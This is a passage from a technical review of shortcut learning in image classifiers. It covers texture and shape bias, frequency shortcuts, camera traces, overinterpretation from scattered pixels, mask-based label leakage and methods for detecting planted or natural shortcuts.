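Every part of an object has a texture, so naming a part does not show whether its texture mattered.

The idea that classifiers rely on texture became popular through a 2019 experiment by Robert Geirhos and colleagues. They combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, as in the cat with elephant skin, and recorded which class people and networks chose. Their measure of shape bias was:

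shape bias = shape choices / (shape choices + texture choices)

People mostly chose the shape, while convolutional networks trained on ImageNet mostly chose the texture. For years, researchers treated this as a basic difference between human and machine vision.

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) identifies three problems with the experiment. The transferred texture often included colour and pieces of the object's outline. It also filled the background, so it covered far more of the picture than the shape did. The human participants answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have nudged them towards shape.

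Burgert and colleagues suppressed one cue at a time, instead of setting cues against each other, and measured the loss of accuracy. They disrupted global shape by cutting each picture into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffling the pieces. A 6 by 6 grid, with pieces about 37 pixels wide, also broke up local shape, such as the form of an ear. They smoothed away texture with a filter that preserves strong edges, and removed colour by converting pictures to greyscale. Twenty people and a range of networks sorted 800 ImageNet pictures into 16 categories. The table shows the share of the original accuracy that remained.

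| | Global shape suppressed | Local shape suppressed | Texture suppressed | Colour suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 95% | 65% | 93% | 97% |
| ViT | 93% | 64% | 92% | 98% |
| CLIP ViT | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

The older ResNet50 kept most of its accuracy without fine texture but lost almost three-quarters of it when the local shapes were broken up. This undermines the claim that convolutional networks inherently favour texture. The two versions of ResNet50 have the same architecture but differ greatly, so much of the difference between the networks and people came from training. The result is mildly encouraging for explanations by parts, because part names describe local shapes such as beaks and ears.

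The comparison between columns is less reliable than the comparison between rows. By Burgert and colleagues' own measures, the smoothing filter left about 52% of the texture, while the 6 by 6 shuffle left only 18% of the shape. Stronger smoothing would probably have reduced accuracy further, but it would also have damaged shape. Shuffling also adds artificial edges. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that the features can't be fully separated. They also found that reliance on each feature varies with the task, and that networks for satellite and aerial pictures rely much more on texture.

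Researchers still disagree about how to measure shape bias. In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) show that many pictures from the 2019 experiment are hard to recognise, including a keyboard whose shape disappears under an elephant-skin texture. They also object to the ratio used to measure shape bias, because a network that recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same score as one that recognises 80% and 20%.

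Kim and colleagues built a new test with separate pictures for shape and texture, using classes that people can recognise by the cue being tested. ImageNet-trained convolutional networks recognised 46% of the shapes and 63% of the textures, compared with 4% and 21% in the older pictures when all 1,000 labels were available. These results show that the networks can use both cues. They don't restore the old texture claim, because the shape pictures show different things (such as clocks) from the texture pictures (such as strawberries), and the two groups may not be equally difficult.

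### Frequency shortcuts

A Fourier transform rewrites a picture as a sum of striped waves, each with its own spacing, direction and strength. A wave's spatial frequency is the number of its stripes that fit across the picture. Low frequencies describe broad areas of light and dark, and high frequencies describe fine detail such as fur. Each wave extends across the entire picture, so it can't be isolated by outlining a region, and masking one part changes many frequencies.

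A frequency shortcut is a small set of frequencies that is enough for a classifier to recognise a class. Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio (2025), in *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?*, search for such sets in stages:

1. Divide the grid of all frequencies into large blocks and randomly select 60% of them. Repeat this many times to get many candidate sets.
2. For each candidate, remove all other frequencies from a sample of training pictures, run the classifier and record how large its error is for each class.
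3. For each class, keep the candidates with the smallest error. Divide them into smaller blocks and select 60% again.
4. After the last stage, keep the best candidate for each class.

The six stages used for ImageNet leave 0.6⁶, or about 5%, of the frequencies. The four used for CIFAR-10 leave about 15%, according to Wang and colleagues.

An earlier method removed one frequency at a time, so it missed frequencies that matter only in combination, just as removing single regions finds no cause in the duck example. In a test with ten ImageNet classes, a ResNet18 recognised 88% of airliners from the frequencies the new search selected, but only 8% from those the old method selected. For hummingbirds, the figures were 52% and 40%. The new search took 220 hours on all of ImageNet, compared with an estimated 8,500 for the old one.

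Repeated searches on CIFAR-10 did not always find the same frequencies. For airplanes, the direction of the stripes varied between runs. A classifier can evidently have several sufficient sets of frequencies, just as it can have several sufficient sets of pixels.

Wang and colleagues found frequency shortcuts in two convolutional networks (ResNet18 and ResNet50), a vision transformer (ViT-B) and CCT, which combines convolution with a transformer. The clearest case was the class "window screen", where ResNet18 recognised 66% of the ordinary pictures but 94% of the filtered ones. ResNet50 and ViT-B behaved similarly.

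The 94% should be interpreted with some caution because it doesn't account for false alarms. A filter that keeps only a few frequencies could make many pictures look like a mesh, and a classifier might then label almost anything "window screen". Applying the same filter to images from other classes would test this.

The effect of these shortcuts on unfamiliar pictures depends on whether the pictures keep their texture. The table compares accuracy on classes with frequency shortcuts to accuracy on the other classes.

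| Test pictures | Texture | Accuracy on shortcut classes |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-v2: new photographs collected by the original method | Kept | Higher |
| ImageNet-C: photographs with noise, blur or weather effects | Mostly kept | Higher |
| FGSM: tiny pixel changes designed to cause errors | Mostly kept | Higher |
| ImageNet-Sketch: drawings | Mostly lost | About the same |
| ImageNet-R: cartoons, paintings and toys | Lost or changed | Lower |

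Most of the shortcuts correspond to textures. Snow added to a photograph leaves much of an animal's skin pattern visible, so the shortcut still works, but a cartoon of the animal may have no skin pattern. A classifier can therefore do well on several standard robustness tests while relying on a cue that fails on other images, such as cartoons.

The same classes were also easier on the ordinary test set, so the higher scores don't prove that the shortcuts helped. The reversal on ImageNet-R is stronger evidence, because the advantage disappears along with the texture. Wang and colleagues go further and call frequency shortcuts an explicit cause of texture bias. That is hard to reconcile with the small losses that Burgert and colleagues measured after smoothing texture away, although a few classes could depend on texture even if most do not.

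CCT had the most frequency shortcuts but was more robust than ResNet50. Both had about 80% accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures, but CCT scored 58% on ImageNet-C and ResNet50 scored 49%. Wang and colleagues suggest that CCT learned other features alongside its shortcuts. This is plausible but still a guess, because the networks differ in other ways.

### Traces of the camera

A photograph also carries traces of the camera and the software that processed it, usually too faint for people to notice. Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (*Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, 2025) looked for these traces in 47 vision encoders, networks that turn a picture into a list of numbers for other programs to use. They trained a simple classifier to guess the camera's manufacturer from those numbers. They masked the central 95% of each picture so that the classifier couldn't use the subject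 of the photograph as a clue.

Random guessing among the nine manufacturers would be right 11% of the time. Predictions from every CLIP-type encoder were right more than 20% of the time, and some encoders exceeded 30%. The thin border that remained was enough for these predictions, so masking a bird or its feeder would not remove this cue.

The traces can also interfere with recognition. Ramos and colleagues photographed 730 objects and scenes with both a smartphone and an older digital camera, then used the encoders to find the matching picture. One encoder was almost always right, but its accuracy fell below 85% when the incorrect options came from the same type of camera as the original picture.

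*Invisible Shortcuts* (Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues, 2026) later traced this sensitivity to shortcut learning. Photographers tend to use different equipment and settings for different subjects. In a large collection of captioned web pictures, for instance, photographs of football were taken at longer focal lengths than photographs of plots of land. A network can use such differences to predict the label or caption.

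To test this, the researchers assigned each ImageNet class one of 22 JPEG compression settings and varied how consistently its training pictures used that setting. As the link between class and compression became stronger, a ResNet50 encoded more information about compression. Its accuracy fell on ordinary test pictures but rose on test pictures with the same artificial link. It also encoded more information about the camera's manufacturer and aperture, which the researchers had not linked to the classes.

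They then trained CLIP-type networks on three sets of 6.4 million captioned photographs. The link between camera settings and subject was natural in one set, strengthened in another and weakened in the third. Strengthening the link consistently made camera settings interfere more with recognition, and weakening it tended to reduce the interference.

The natural link between compression and class in ImageNet is weak, at 0.047 on a scale from 0 to 1, and weak artificial links caused no noticeable drop in accuracy. Compression traces therefore probably reduce an ordinary ImageNet classifier's accuracy very little on its usual test set. They could matter more on pictures from a new source.

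Training with random colour changes, blur and greyscale made a ResNet50 less sensitive to all these camera traces. Its accuracy rose from 34.5% to 37.7% on ImageNet-R and from 26.4% to 30.0% on ImageNet-Sketch. Blur and greyscale also tend to reduce reliance on texture and colour, so lower sensitivity to camera traces may explain only part of the gain.

### Spurious cues in CLIP-type models

CLIP matches pictures to written class names, so it needs no training on ImageNet's labels. In *From What to How*, Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025) tested whether this protects it from ImageNet's shortcuts, using 50 of the cues from Neuhaus and colleagues and others they found in CLIP. CLIP with written class names separated real members of a class from misleading pictures better than simple classifiers trained on CLIP's image features. A likely reason is that a classifier trained on ImageNet's labels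 learns which objects happen to accompany each class in that dataset.

The protection is only partial. Larger versions of CLIP did better. More detailed class descriptions made almost no difference for spurious cues, but helped much more with ambiguous names such as "crane", which can mean a bird or a machine. CLIP handled such names and text inside images worse than the trained classifiers did.

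Dreyer and colleagues also show that a classifier trained on CLIP features can learn a shortcut that has no outline, such as a color. They trained a classifier to detect melanoma from the features of a CLIP model for skin pictures. Adding a red tint to the pictures lowered its accuracy on melanomas from 80.5% to 59.9% and raised its accuracy on other lesions from 68.1% to 82.8%, so it had treated redness as a sign that a lesion was not melanoma.

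Shortcuts also affect models that answer questions about pictures in words. *SpurLens* (2025) tests 32 possible cues, suggested by GPT-4, for each of the 100 classes in Spurious ImageNet, and reports the cue that made the largest difference to how often a model recognised the object. For the tench, a fish, the largest difference was 22 percentage points for Llama 3.2, with reeds as the cue, and 5 points for GPT-4o-mini. Choosing the largest of 32 differences exaggerates the effect, so the small gaps could be due to chance, but that is less likely for a gap of 22 points.

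## Shortcuts made of scattered pixels in CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Carter and colleagues use the term "overinterpretation" for when a network finds strong evidence for a class in pixels that mean nothing to a person, as their CIFAR-10 networks did with 5% of the pixels. They conclude that CIFAR-10 and ImageNet contain real statistical patterns that networks can learn instead of learning to recognise objects. The networks' confident labels are well established, but the conclusion about the datasets is less secure, because the choice of which pixels to keep can itself reveal the class.

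### Backward selection

Carter and colleagues find sufficient sets by backward selection, which starts from the full picture and removes one pixel at a time:

1. Mask each remaining pixel in turn and record the classifier's confidence in its original label.
2. Permanently mask the pixel whose removal leaves the confidence highest.
3. Repeat until every pixel is masked.
4. Restore the pixels in reverse order, starting with the last one removed, until the confidence reaches a threshold such as 99%.

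Masked pixels take the mean colour of the dataset. Removing any single pixel from the resulting set would put it below the threshold, because step 2 has already tested every such removal and none met the threshold. A much smaller set may still meet it, since real classifiers are not monotonic. Unlike ReX, backward selection treats every pixel separately from the start, so its sets can be scattered across the picture.

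A picture with n pixels takes about n²/2 classifier runs. That is roughly 525,000 runs for a CIFAR-10 picture, which took 30 to 60 seconds, but 4 billion for the 299 by 299 pictures that the ImageNet network Inception v3 uses. For ImageNet, Carter and colleagues therefore use the gradient of the confidence with respect to the mask, which estimates in one calculation how masking each pixel would change the confidence, and then mask 100 pixels at a time. The program checks each final set on the classifier, so the sets are still sufficient, but they may be larger than necessary.

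### Fifty-one pixels of a CIFAR-10 picture

With a threshold of 99%, the sufficient sets for three convolutional networks averaged 2.2% to 2.5% of the picture, or 22 to 26 pixels. For most tests, Carter and colleagues instead kept the last 5% of pixels to survive backward selection, or 51 of 1,024. They also trained new networks on these subsets alone, and others on 51 pixels chosen at random. The table shows accuracy on test pictures.

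| Network | Original network, full pictures | Original network, chosen pixels | New network, chosen pixels | New network, random pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 92.5% | 92.5% | 92.5% | 50.3% |
| ResNet18 | 95.2% | 94.8% | 95.0% | 51.3% |
| VGG16 | 93.7% | 93.3% | 92.6% | 53.7% |

The original networks were slightly more confident on the chosen pixels than on the full pictures, by 1 to 4 percentage points on average. On random pixels their accuracy was about 10%, the same as guessing. Overconfidence doesn't explain why the sets are so small, because when the researchers adjusted ResNet18 so that its confidence better matched its accuracy, the average set grew only from 2.5% to 3.5% of the picture.

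Four people then tried to classify 100 pictures that the networks had labelled correctly with at least 99% confidence. They were right 19.2% of the time when shown 5% of the pixels, 40.0% with 30% and 68.2% with half. In an earlier test, people classified about 94% of full CIFAR-10 pictures correctly. Carter and colleagues suggest that colour helped people do better than chance, since blue sky is a clue that the picture shows an airplane, a ship or a bird.

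The comparison favours the networks, because backward selection chose pixels that were useful to them. People would presumably have scored higher with pixels chosen to help them, such as those along an outline. But the test only needed to show that people can't recognise images from the pixels the networks use, and the gap is too large to be explained by having only four participants.

### Larger sets on ImageNet

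Inception v3 needed an average of 9.1% of an ImageNet picture's pixels to keep 90% confidence. The class averages ranged from 1.1% for "bearskin" to 40.0% for "English foxhound". In the published examples, these pixels often lay outside the labelled object. The pixels for a pizza followed the shape of the plate and the table behind it, those for a giant panda included bamboo, and those for a traffic light and a street sign were in the sky. Plates and bamboo are ordinary shortcuts that people can name, unlike most of the CIFAR-10 patterns.

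Across 1,000 pictures, the sets were concentrated along the borders, which Carter and colleagues take as a sign that the network relies heavily on backgrounds. Their own checks on CIFAR-10 give a reason to doubt this. The gradient version of the search produced sets near the edges, but the exhaustive version did not show the same pattern on the same kinds of network. ResNet20's pixels did gather along the bottom border in the exhaustive search, but they moved towards the centre when the researchers broke ties between pixels at random. Carter and colleagues reply, correctly, that every set is sufficient wherever it lies, but the location depends partly on which sufficient set the search finds.

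Kelly and colleagues got quite different results for Inception v3 with ReX. The model needed about 24% of the picture to keep the same label, even though they didn't require 90% confidence. The studies used different pictures, and a search that can pick individual pixels has more ways to find a small set. Set size is a poor general warning sign of an error, because Carter and colleagues found smaller sets for misclassified pictures than for correctly classified ones on CIFAR-10, while Kelly and colleagues found the reverse on ImageNet.

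A new Inception v3 trained on the chosen 10% of pixels in each ImageNet picture reached 71.4% accuracy, compared with 77.2% for the original network on full pictures. This is less surprising than the CIFAR-10 result, because a network trained on a random 10% reached 64.5%. When an answer counted as correct if the right class was among the top five, the network trained on random pixels scored higher than the one trained on chosen pixels, at 85.4% against 83.7%.

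A tenth of a 299 by 299 picture is about 8,940 pixels, almost nine times as many as a whole CIFAR-10 picture contains. If those pixels are spread at random, they form a coarse copy of the photograph. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2026) shows that the arrangement of the removed pixels matters a great deal. A network trained and tested on photographs of 200 bird species with 90% of the pixels removed at random was 62% accurate, but only 5% accurate when the removed pixels formed a single random rectangle.

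### How a mask can reveal the class

Carter and colleagues argue that the chosen pixels must contain valid signals, since new networks can learn from them and then classify test pictures correctly. This assumes that the new networks learn from the pixels' values. But they could also learn from the pixels' positions, which may carry information about the rest of the picture because the program used the whole picture to choose them.

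*Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) demonstrates the problem on handwritten digits. In L2X, the method it examines, one network selects pixels and a second network, trained alongside it, predicts the digit from the selection. With a single pixel per picture, the second network was 96% accurate. One pixel's brightness cannot distinguish ten digits that well, but the first network can recognise the digit and learn to signal it by selecting a pixel in a different position for each digit. *Hide&Seek* (2026) shows that such methods can also leak information under looser conditions, with no limit on the number of classes.

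Backward selection does not train a selector to send messages, but its masks could still depend on the class. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, separate the two sources of information with an identity:

I(x′; C) = I(x′; C | M) + I(M; C) − I(M; C | x′)

C is the class, M is the mask and x′ is the masked picture. I stands for mutual information, which measures in bits how much one thing tells us about another, and a vertical bar means "given". The terms on the right are:

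- **Feature information**, I(x′; C | M): what the masked picture tells us about the class once we know the mask.
- **Mask information**, I(M; C): what the mask alone tells us about the class.
- **Mitigator**, I(M; C | x′): what the mask would still tell us about the class after we had seen the masked picture.

Suppose cats and dogs are equally common, and a program keeps one pixel of each picture, on the left for cats and on the right for dogs. The pixel is always the same grey, so the feature information is zero. Its position gives the class, so the mask information is one bit. If the rest of the picture is black, the grey pixel's position is visible and the mitigator is zero. The masked picture then carries one bit about the class, enough for perfect accuracy. If the rest is filled with the same grey, all the masked pictures look identical. The mitigator is then one bit, which cancels the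 mask information, and no classifier can do better than guessing.

Rong and colleagues measured the leak on CIFAR-10 by training a ResNet18 on masks alone, with no pixel values. They made the masks from the importance rankings of two gradient-based explanation methods and their variants. The best accuracy was almost 80%, against 85% for a network trained on full pictures. They also trained a small network to detect pixels filled with a fixed colour, and it made almost no errors. The mitigator is therefore close to zero under this kind of masking, and a new network can use nearly all the class information in the mask.

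Such a leak is itself a shortcut created by the experiment. In *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)*, Park, Seo and colleagues (2024) describe it as a spurious correlation between mask and label that a retrained network exploits.

### Whether leakage explains the CIFAR-10 accuracy

The tests by Carter and colleagues meet the conditions for a leak. They filled the masked pixels with a fixed colour, and used a trained classifier to choose the pixels in both the training and test pictures. The choice of pixels could encode the class, because a choice of 51 positions out of 1,024 can carry up to 288 bits, and identifying one of ten classes takes only 3.3 bits.

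As a precaution, they selected pixels that supported the classifier's predicted label instead of the true one, which keeps the true labels of misclassified pictures from leaking. But the predictions were right for at least 92% of the test pictures, so leaking the predicted label would be almost as useful as leaking the true one. In *Don't be fooled*, Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023) prove that selecting by the predicted label cannot, on average, make the true label more predictable than the full picture does, but can make the predicted class look more likely than it is.

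One ResNet18 reached 94.8% accuracy on the 51 pixels selected using that network. Other networks trained on full pictures scored much lower on the same pixels: 25.8% for a second ResNet18, 29.2% for a ResNet20 and 27.5% for a VGG16. But new networks trained on these pixel subsets reached about 95%, whatever their architecture.

Both results would be explained if the choice of pixels itself carried information about the class. A new network trained on thousands of subsets can learn which arrangements of pixels go with which class, but networks trained on full pictures have had no chance to learn this. The accuracy of ResNet20 also supports this explanation. It scored 92.5% when trained on full pictures and 94.9% when trained on the pixels chosen by ResNet18. It is hard to see how ResNet20 could do better with 51 pixels than with all 1,024 unless the choice carried some of the information that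 ResNet18 had extracted from the whole picture. On corrupted versions of the test pictures, ResNet20's accuracy was 75.1% with the chosen pixels and 69.4% with full pictures.

This explanation remains an inference, because Carter and colleagues did not train a network on the positions alone, and no later study seems to have done so for their subsets. Rong and colleagues tested masks from other methods. Carter and colleagues instead say the transfer failed because many patterns predict the labels and each network relies on its own. A new network could then learn whichever patterns the subsets contain. That is also plausible, but it doesn't explain ResNet20's improvement as easily.

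A selection can also give away the class by what it leaves out. Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath give the example of a hospital note in which a patient "denies chest pain". An explanation that omits "denies" makes the patient look much sicker. Hiding everything doglike in a picture of a cat would make "cat" easier to guess, even if the positions of the remaining pixels gave no information about the class. Under the definition in *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage* (2024), which covers both kinds of leak, a selector leaks the label if knowing that it made the selection changes the probability of the label.

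Training a network on the positions alone would therefore measure only part of the leak. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues suggest another check, EVAL-X, which trains the judging network on randomly masked pictures. Random positions carry no information about the class, so this network learns to use only the pixel values. Carter and colleagues trained such networks on random 5% subsets, but report their accuracy only on random subsets and full pictures. Testing them on the chosen pixels would take little extra work. A high score would not fully rule out a leak, because *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding* (Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath, 2024) proves that EVAL-X can fail to rank explanations without such hidden information above those that have it. The paper proposes a stricter score, STRIPE-X.

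New networks classified 50% to 54% of the CIFAR-10 test pictures correctly from random subsets of 51 pixels, about five times as many as by guessing. A leak cannot inflate this estimate, so scattered pixels do carry information about the class. However, these results do not show that the information is sufficient for 92% to 95% accuracy.

### What the original network's labels show

The objection about retraining does not apply to the original networks, because they never trained on the subsets and so could not have learned a code from them. They still label the subsets correctly, usually with high confidence, even though people cannot recognise anything in them. A sufficient set of pixels therefore need not include a recognisable part of any object.

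It is less clear that the networks rely on these pixels when given the whole picture. With 95% of the picture masked, the label may partly reflect missingness bias. Even without retraining, the outline of a mask can act as a cue. *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022) notes that a hole shaped like sunglasses can help an ImageNet network identify the missing object. Scattered pixels have no such outline, and random ones produce only chance accuracy, so the networks do respond to the particular selection. But backward selection tests half a million masked versions of each picture and keeps the pixels that best preserve the label, so it may find pixels that produce the label only when the rest are masked.

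A search this flexible can find support for labels that are plainly wrong. *Optimizing Relevance Maps of Vision Transformers Improves Robustness* (2022) applied the gradient version to a vision transformer, using four random ImageNet pictures and five random classes for each. For every combination, the search found a sparse set of pixels that gave the chosen class a confidence above 90%. The paper concludes that these sets do not necessarily explain the original decision, and compares the search to an adversarial attack.

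Carter and colleagues distinguish their pixel subsets from adversarial examples because their method leaves the kept pixels unchanged. This is a real difference, but masking the other 95% of the pixels also changes the picture drastically. The transformer test used very few pictures, and its result may not carry over to small convolutional networks. The test would be easy to repeat on CIFAR-10. If 51 pixels from a picture of a frog could produce "truck" as readily as "frog", the subset for "frog" would reveal little about how the network recognised the animal.

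Another useful test would mask the 51 pixels and leave the rest of the picture visible. Carter and colleagues report that these pixels are sufficient but not whether they are necessary. If the label stayed the same without them, the network would have other evidence in the picture, perhaps including the frog's head and legs. *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability* (2026) similarly warns against treating its own sufficient masks as a complete account of a model's decision process.

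### Ensembles and input dropout

Carter and colleagues tested two ways to reduce overinterpretation. One was an ensemble, which averages the scores of several networks. An ensemble of five ResNet18 networks reached 96.1% accuracy, compared with an average of 95.2% for a single network, and its sufficient sets were larger. The researchers suggest the sets were larger because they must contain evidence that works for several networks at once.

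They count larger sets as an improvement because people classified pictures better when more pixels were visible. But the people tested saw sets of different sizes chosen by single networks, not by an ensemble. An ensemble might need several patterns that people can't recognize instead of one, which could make it more reliable without making its evidence easier to interpret.

The other remedy, input dropout, sets each pixel to zero with a probability of 20% during both training and testing. It also produced larger sufficient sets. Accuracy fell by 1.0 to 2.6 percentage points on ordinary CIFAR-10 test pictures but rose by 5.3 to 6.3 points on pictures with added noise, blur and other corruptions. Carter and colleagues suspect that randomly zeroing pixels disrupts the spurious patterns.

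The pixel sets grew even though training with missing pixels should make masked pictures more familiar, and so easier to classify from a few pixels. This suggests that the tiny sets in ordinary networks depend partly on how those networks react to unfamiliar gaps. The benefit of dropout may be limited to corrupted pictures. On CIFAR-10.1, a set of 2,000 newer pictures collected in a similar way to the originals, dropout lowered accuracy by 2.1 to 5.2 points.

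## Whether explanations by parts can reveal a shortcut

No list of parts can include the scattered pixels that Carter and colleagues found, because those pixels have no names. People can name many other shortcuts, such as feeders and watermarks, so an explanation by parts could expose them. But reading explanations one picture at a time is slow. If only one horse photograph in ten has a watermark, someone may read many explanations before finding a watermark, and may assume it is peculiar to that picture.

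### Counterfactual Frequency tables

Hinns and Martens (2024), in *Exposing Image Classifier Shortcuts with Counterfactual Frequency (CoF) Tables*, pool the explanations instead:

1. Segmentation software divides each picture into regions and names them.
2. An editing program changes one region at a time, by blurring it, shifting its colour or inpainting it.
3. If the edit changes the classifier's label, the region's name goes on a list.
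4. The table gives the number of times each name is on the list, usually as a percentage.

For a name l, the count is:

CoF(l) = Σₓ Σⱼ 1[name(Sₓⱼ) = l and g(iₓ, Sₓⱼ) ≠ cₓ]

Here Sₓⱼ is region j of picture iₓ, cₓ is the picture's original label, and g is the label after the edit. The bracket equals 1 if both conditions hold and 0 otherwise.

Hinns and Martens illustrate the idea with an imaginary classifier that tells horses from zebras and treats a watermark as a sign of a horse. In its table, watermarks account for 50% of the label changes caused by the edits, and grass and zebras account for 25% each. A reader would notice the watermark immediately.

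These percentages are shares of the label changes, so they don't show how often each region occurs. If 20 pictures had a watermark and 1,000 had grass, editing the watermark would have changed the label every time, and editing the grass only 1% of the time.

This difference mattered when Hinns and Martens tried the example on real ImageNet photographs. They added watermarks to 10% of the horse pictures, about 5% of the training set, and trained a network to about 95% accuracy. The table gives some of their results in both forms.

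| Region | Label changes, as a share of all pictures | Label changes, as a share of cases where the software found the region |
|---|---|---|
| Tree | 5.3% | 16.3% |
| Grass | 4.6% | below 15% |
| Watermark | 1.2% | 24.5% |
| Banner | 1% or less | 23.8% |
| Rock | 1% or less | 21.7% |

The watermark ranked seventh by the first measure and first by the second, where it only narrowly beat "banner". The published percentages are consistent with 27 label changes among about 110 watermarks, and 5 among 21 pictures for "banner". Hinns and Martens also used different edits, inpainting the watermarks but blurring the other regions.

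A more serious limitation is that the table has a watermark row only because the researchers told the software to look for watermarks. Their general segmentation model can assign 133 names, and "watermark" is not one of them. The experiment therefore shows that a table can help confirm a suspected shortcut, but it doesn't show that a table would reveal one nobody suspected.

Hinns and Martens also tested a natural shortcut, the water around ImageNet's rowing boats. They used inpainting to replace the water with grass, which changed ResNet50's label for 68.8% of the regions named "river" and 71.5% of those named "sea". The network probably relies on water, but the added grass may also be evidence for other classes. In one published example, inpainting also altered the faces of the people in the boat and added text to the grass. Replacing the water with different water would show how much of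 the effect comes from the editing.

The results on action photographs are more convincing. The training pictures of climbing all show rock walls, while the test pictures show indoor climbing walls. A network trained on six such actions was 99.4% accurate on the training pictures and 21.4% accurate on the test pictures, so it had clearly learned something that did not carry over. In the climbing class, "rock" accounted for 46.2% of the label changes, and "tree", the next highest, for 11.7%.

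The same experiment may also have missed a shortcut. Most of the training pictures of diving are underwater, but blurring water changed only two labels in that class. The network may have ignored the water, or the diver alone may have been enough for the label. Blurred water may also still look like water, a problem that Hinns and Martens mention.

Editing single regions also misses backup causes, as in the duck example, and OCCAM's pooled effects have the same weakness.

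### A coloured patch on CIFAR-10 dogs

Researchers can test explanations by planting a known shortcut in the training data and checking whether the explanations reveal it. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, the source of the sheep-and-cow example, also reports a test of this kind on the CIFAR-10 classes dog, ship and automobile. The researchers added a coloured square to the lower-right corner of some of the dog training images. They varied the share of dog images with the square from 0% to 100% in 17 steps and trained a small convolutional network from scratch at each step.

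They then tested the networks on ships with the patch and dogs without it. Accuracy on both fell as more of the training dogs had the patch, but it fell much sooner on the ships. No ship in the training set had the patch, and the networks quickly began to label ships with it "dog". The networks still recognised dogs without the patch until nearly all the training dogs had it, so a standard test set would have shown little sign of the problem.

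Removing the patch from a mislabelled ship would presumably restore the right label, so an explanation by parts could find this shortcut if its regions included the patch. The researchers instead looked for the cause in the training pictures. Their method compares the change to the network's weights that would reduce its error on a training picture with the change that would reduce its error on the test picture:

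S = cos(∇L(training picture), ∇L(test picture))

L is the error, and ∇L is its gradient with respect to the weights. If S is strongly negative, learning from the training picture makes the test picture harder to classify. A second gradient shows which of the training picture's pixels affect S most.

For each share of patched dogs, the researchers took five patched ships and, for each ship, the ten most harmful training pictures. They measured what fraction of the most influential 10% of pixels lay inside the patch. This fraction rose as the patch became more common among the dogs, so the method increasingly pointed to the planted cause.

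Five ships per step is a small sample, and someone who did not know about the patch would have had no patched ships to examine. The sheep-and-cow example is closer to real use because the method started from a mislabelled sheep with no patch and led to training pictures of sheep with the patch. However, the method requires the network's weights and training data, and a person still has to identify what the highlighted pixels show.

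### Planted shortcuts across architectures and layers

Suhail and Sethi (2025), in *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers*, compared three architectures on CIFAR-10 and three other datasets. They added a 4-by-4-pixel white patch to each training picture, placed differently for each class, so the patch's position alone identified the class. All the networks were nearly perfect on test pictures with the patches and much worse without them. The drop in accuracy was largest for vision transformers, smaller for simple fully connected networks, and smallest for convolutional networks. Higher learning rates made the drop larger.

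The ranking may not hold for other shortcuts. Convolutional filters respond to a patch the same way wherever it is, which could make it harder for them to use a cue based only on position. Transformers also tend to learn poorly from small datasets, so some of their drop may come from recognizing the objects poorly rather than relying more on the patch. A comparison with networks trained on unpatched pictures would separate these two causes.

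*On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (Tsoy and Konstantinov, 2025) compares training on clean and skewed versions of CIFAR-10. Tsoy and Konstantinov blended a small handwritten digit into the corner of each picture. The digit was random in the clean training set and matched the class in over 99% of pictures in the skewed set. They started from networks pretrained on ImageNet and measured errors on clean test pictures.

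| Network | Error after clean training | Error after skewed training |
|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Ti (a small vision transformer) | 3.4% | 17.5% |
| ResNet18 | 4.3% | 25.3% |
| VGG11 | 7.2% | 52.4% |
| ConvNeXt-T | 1.9% | 11.6% |

Here the transformer was less affected than two of the three convolutional networks. Pretraining and the type of cue probably matter at least as much as the architecture.

To find which layers caused the extra errors, Tsoy and Konstantinov also divided each network into six blocks and trained some on clean pictures and the rest on skewed ones. When only the final layer learned from clean pictures, 76% to 81% of the extra errors disappeared, so the earlier layers had kept most of the information needed to recognise the objects. When only the final layer learned from skewed pictures, almost no extra errors appeared. The shortcut therefore needed both earlier layers that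 encoded the digit and a final layer that relied on it.

They conclude that no single layer contains the shortcut. This is strictly true, since keeping one block clean never removed all the extra errors, but the shortcut was still fairly localized: keeping only ConvNeXt's fourth block clean removed 76% of them. The most important block also depended on the cue. In photographs of faces where hair colour was linked to gender, the networks encoded the cue in later blocks than they encoded the digits. Methods that name features at one layer, such as LAD, could therefore miss a shortcut by examining the wrong layer.

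### Shortcuts that the user does not suspect

In most of these experiments, the researchers knew what they were looking for. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) asked whether explanations help people who don't know what to look for. They used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, and planted a signal (a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background) in the training pictures of one class.

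The first step was to check that the networks had learned the shortcut. A network counted as relying on a signal if adding that signal to pictures from other classes changed more than 85% of its labels to the class linked to that signal. A network counted as normal if this figure was below 10% for every signal and class.

The study tested three types of explanation:

- **Saliency maps** from four gradient-based methods: plain gradients, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation.
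- **Concept rankings** from TCAV, which estimates how strongly a class depends on concepts that the user supplies.
- **Training-picture rankings**, which list the training pictures with the most influence on a decision.

None of these methods removes named parts from a picture, so the results do not apply directly to HOLMES, OCCAM or Counterfactual Frequency tables.

The saliency maps and TCAV could detect the tag and the stripes if the user knew to test for them, but struggled with the blur even then. To simulate a user who didn't know about the signal, Adebayo and colleagues took pictures without it and compared the maps from a network that relied on the signal with those from a normal network. If the maps were similar, the user would have no warning. On a scale where 1 means identical, the similarity for the hospital tag on hand X-rays was 0.75 for guided backpropagation and 0.35 to 0.39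 for the other three methods.

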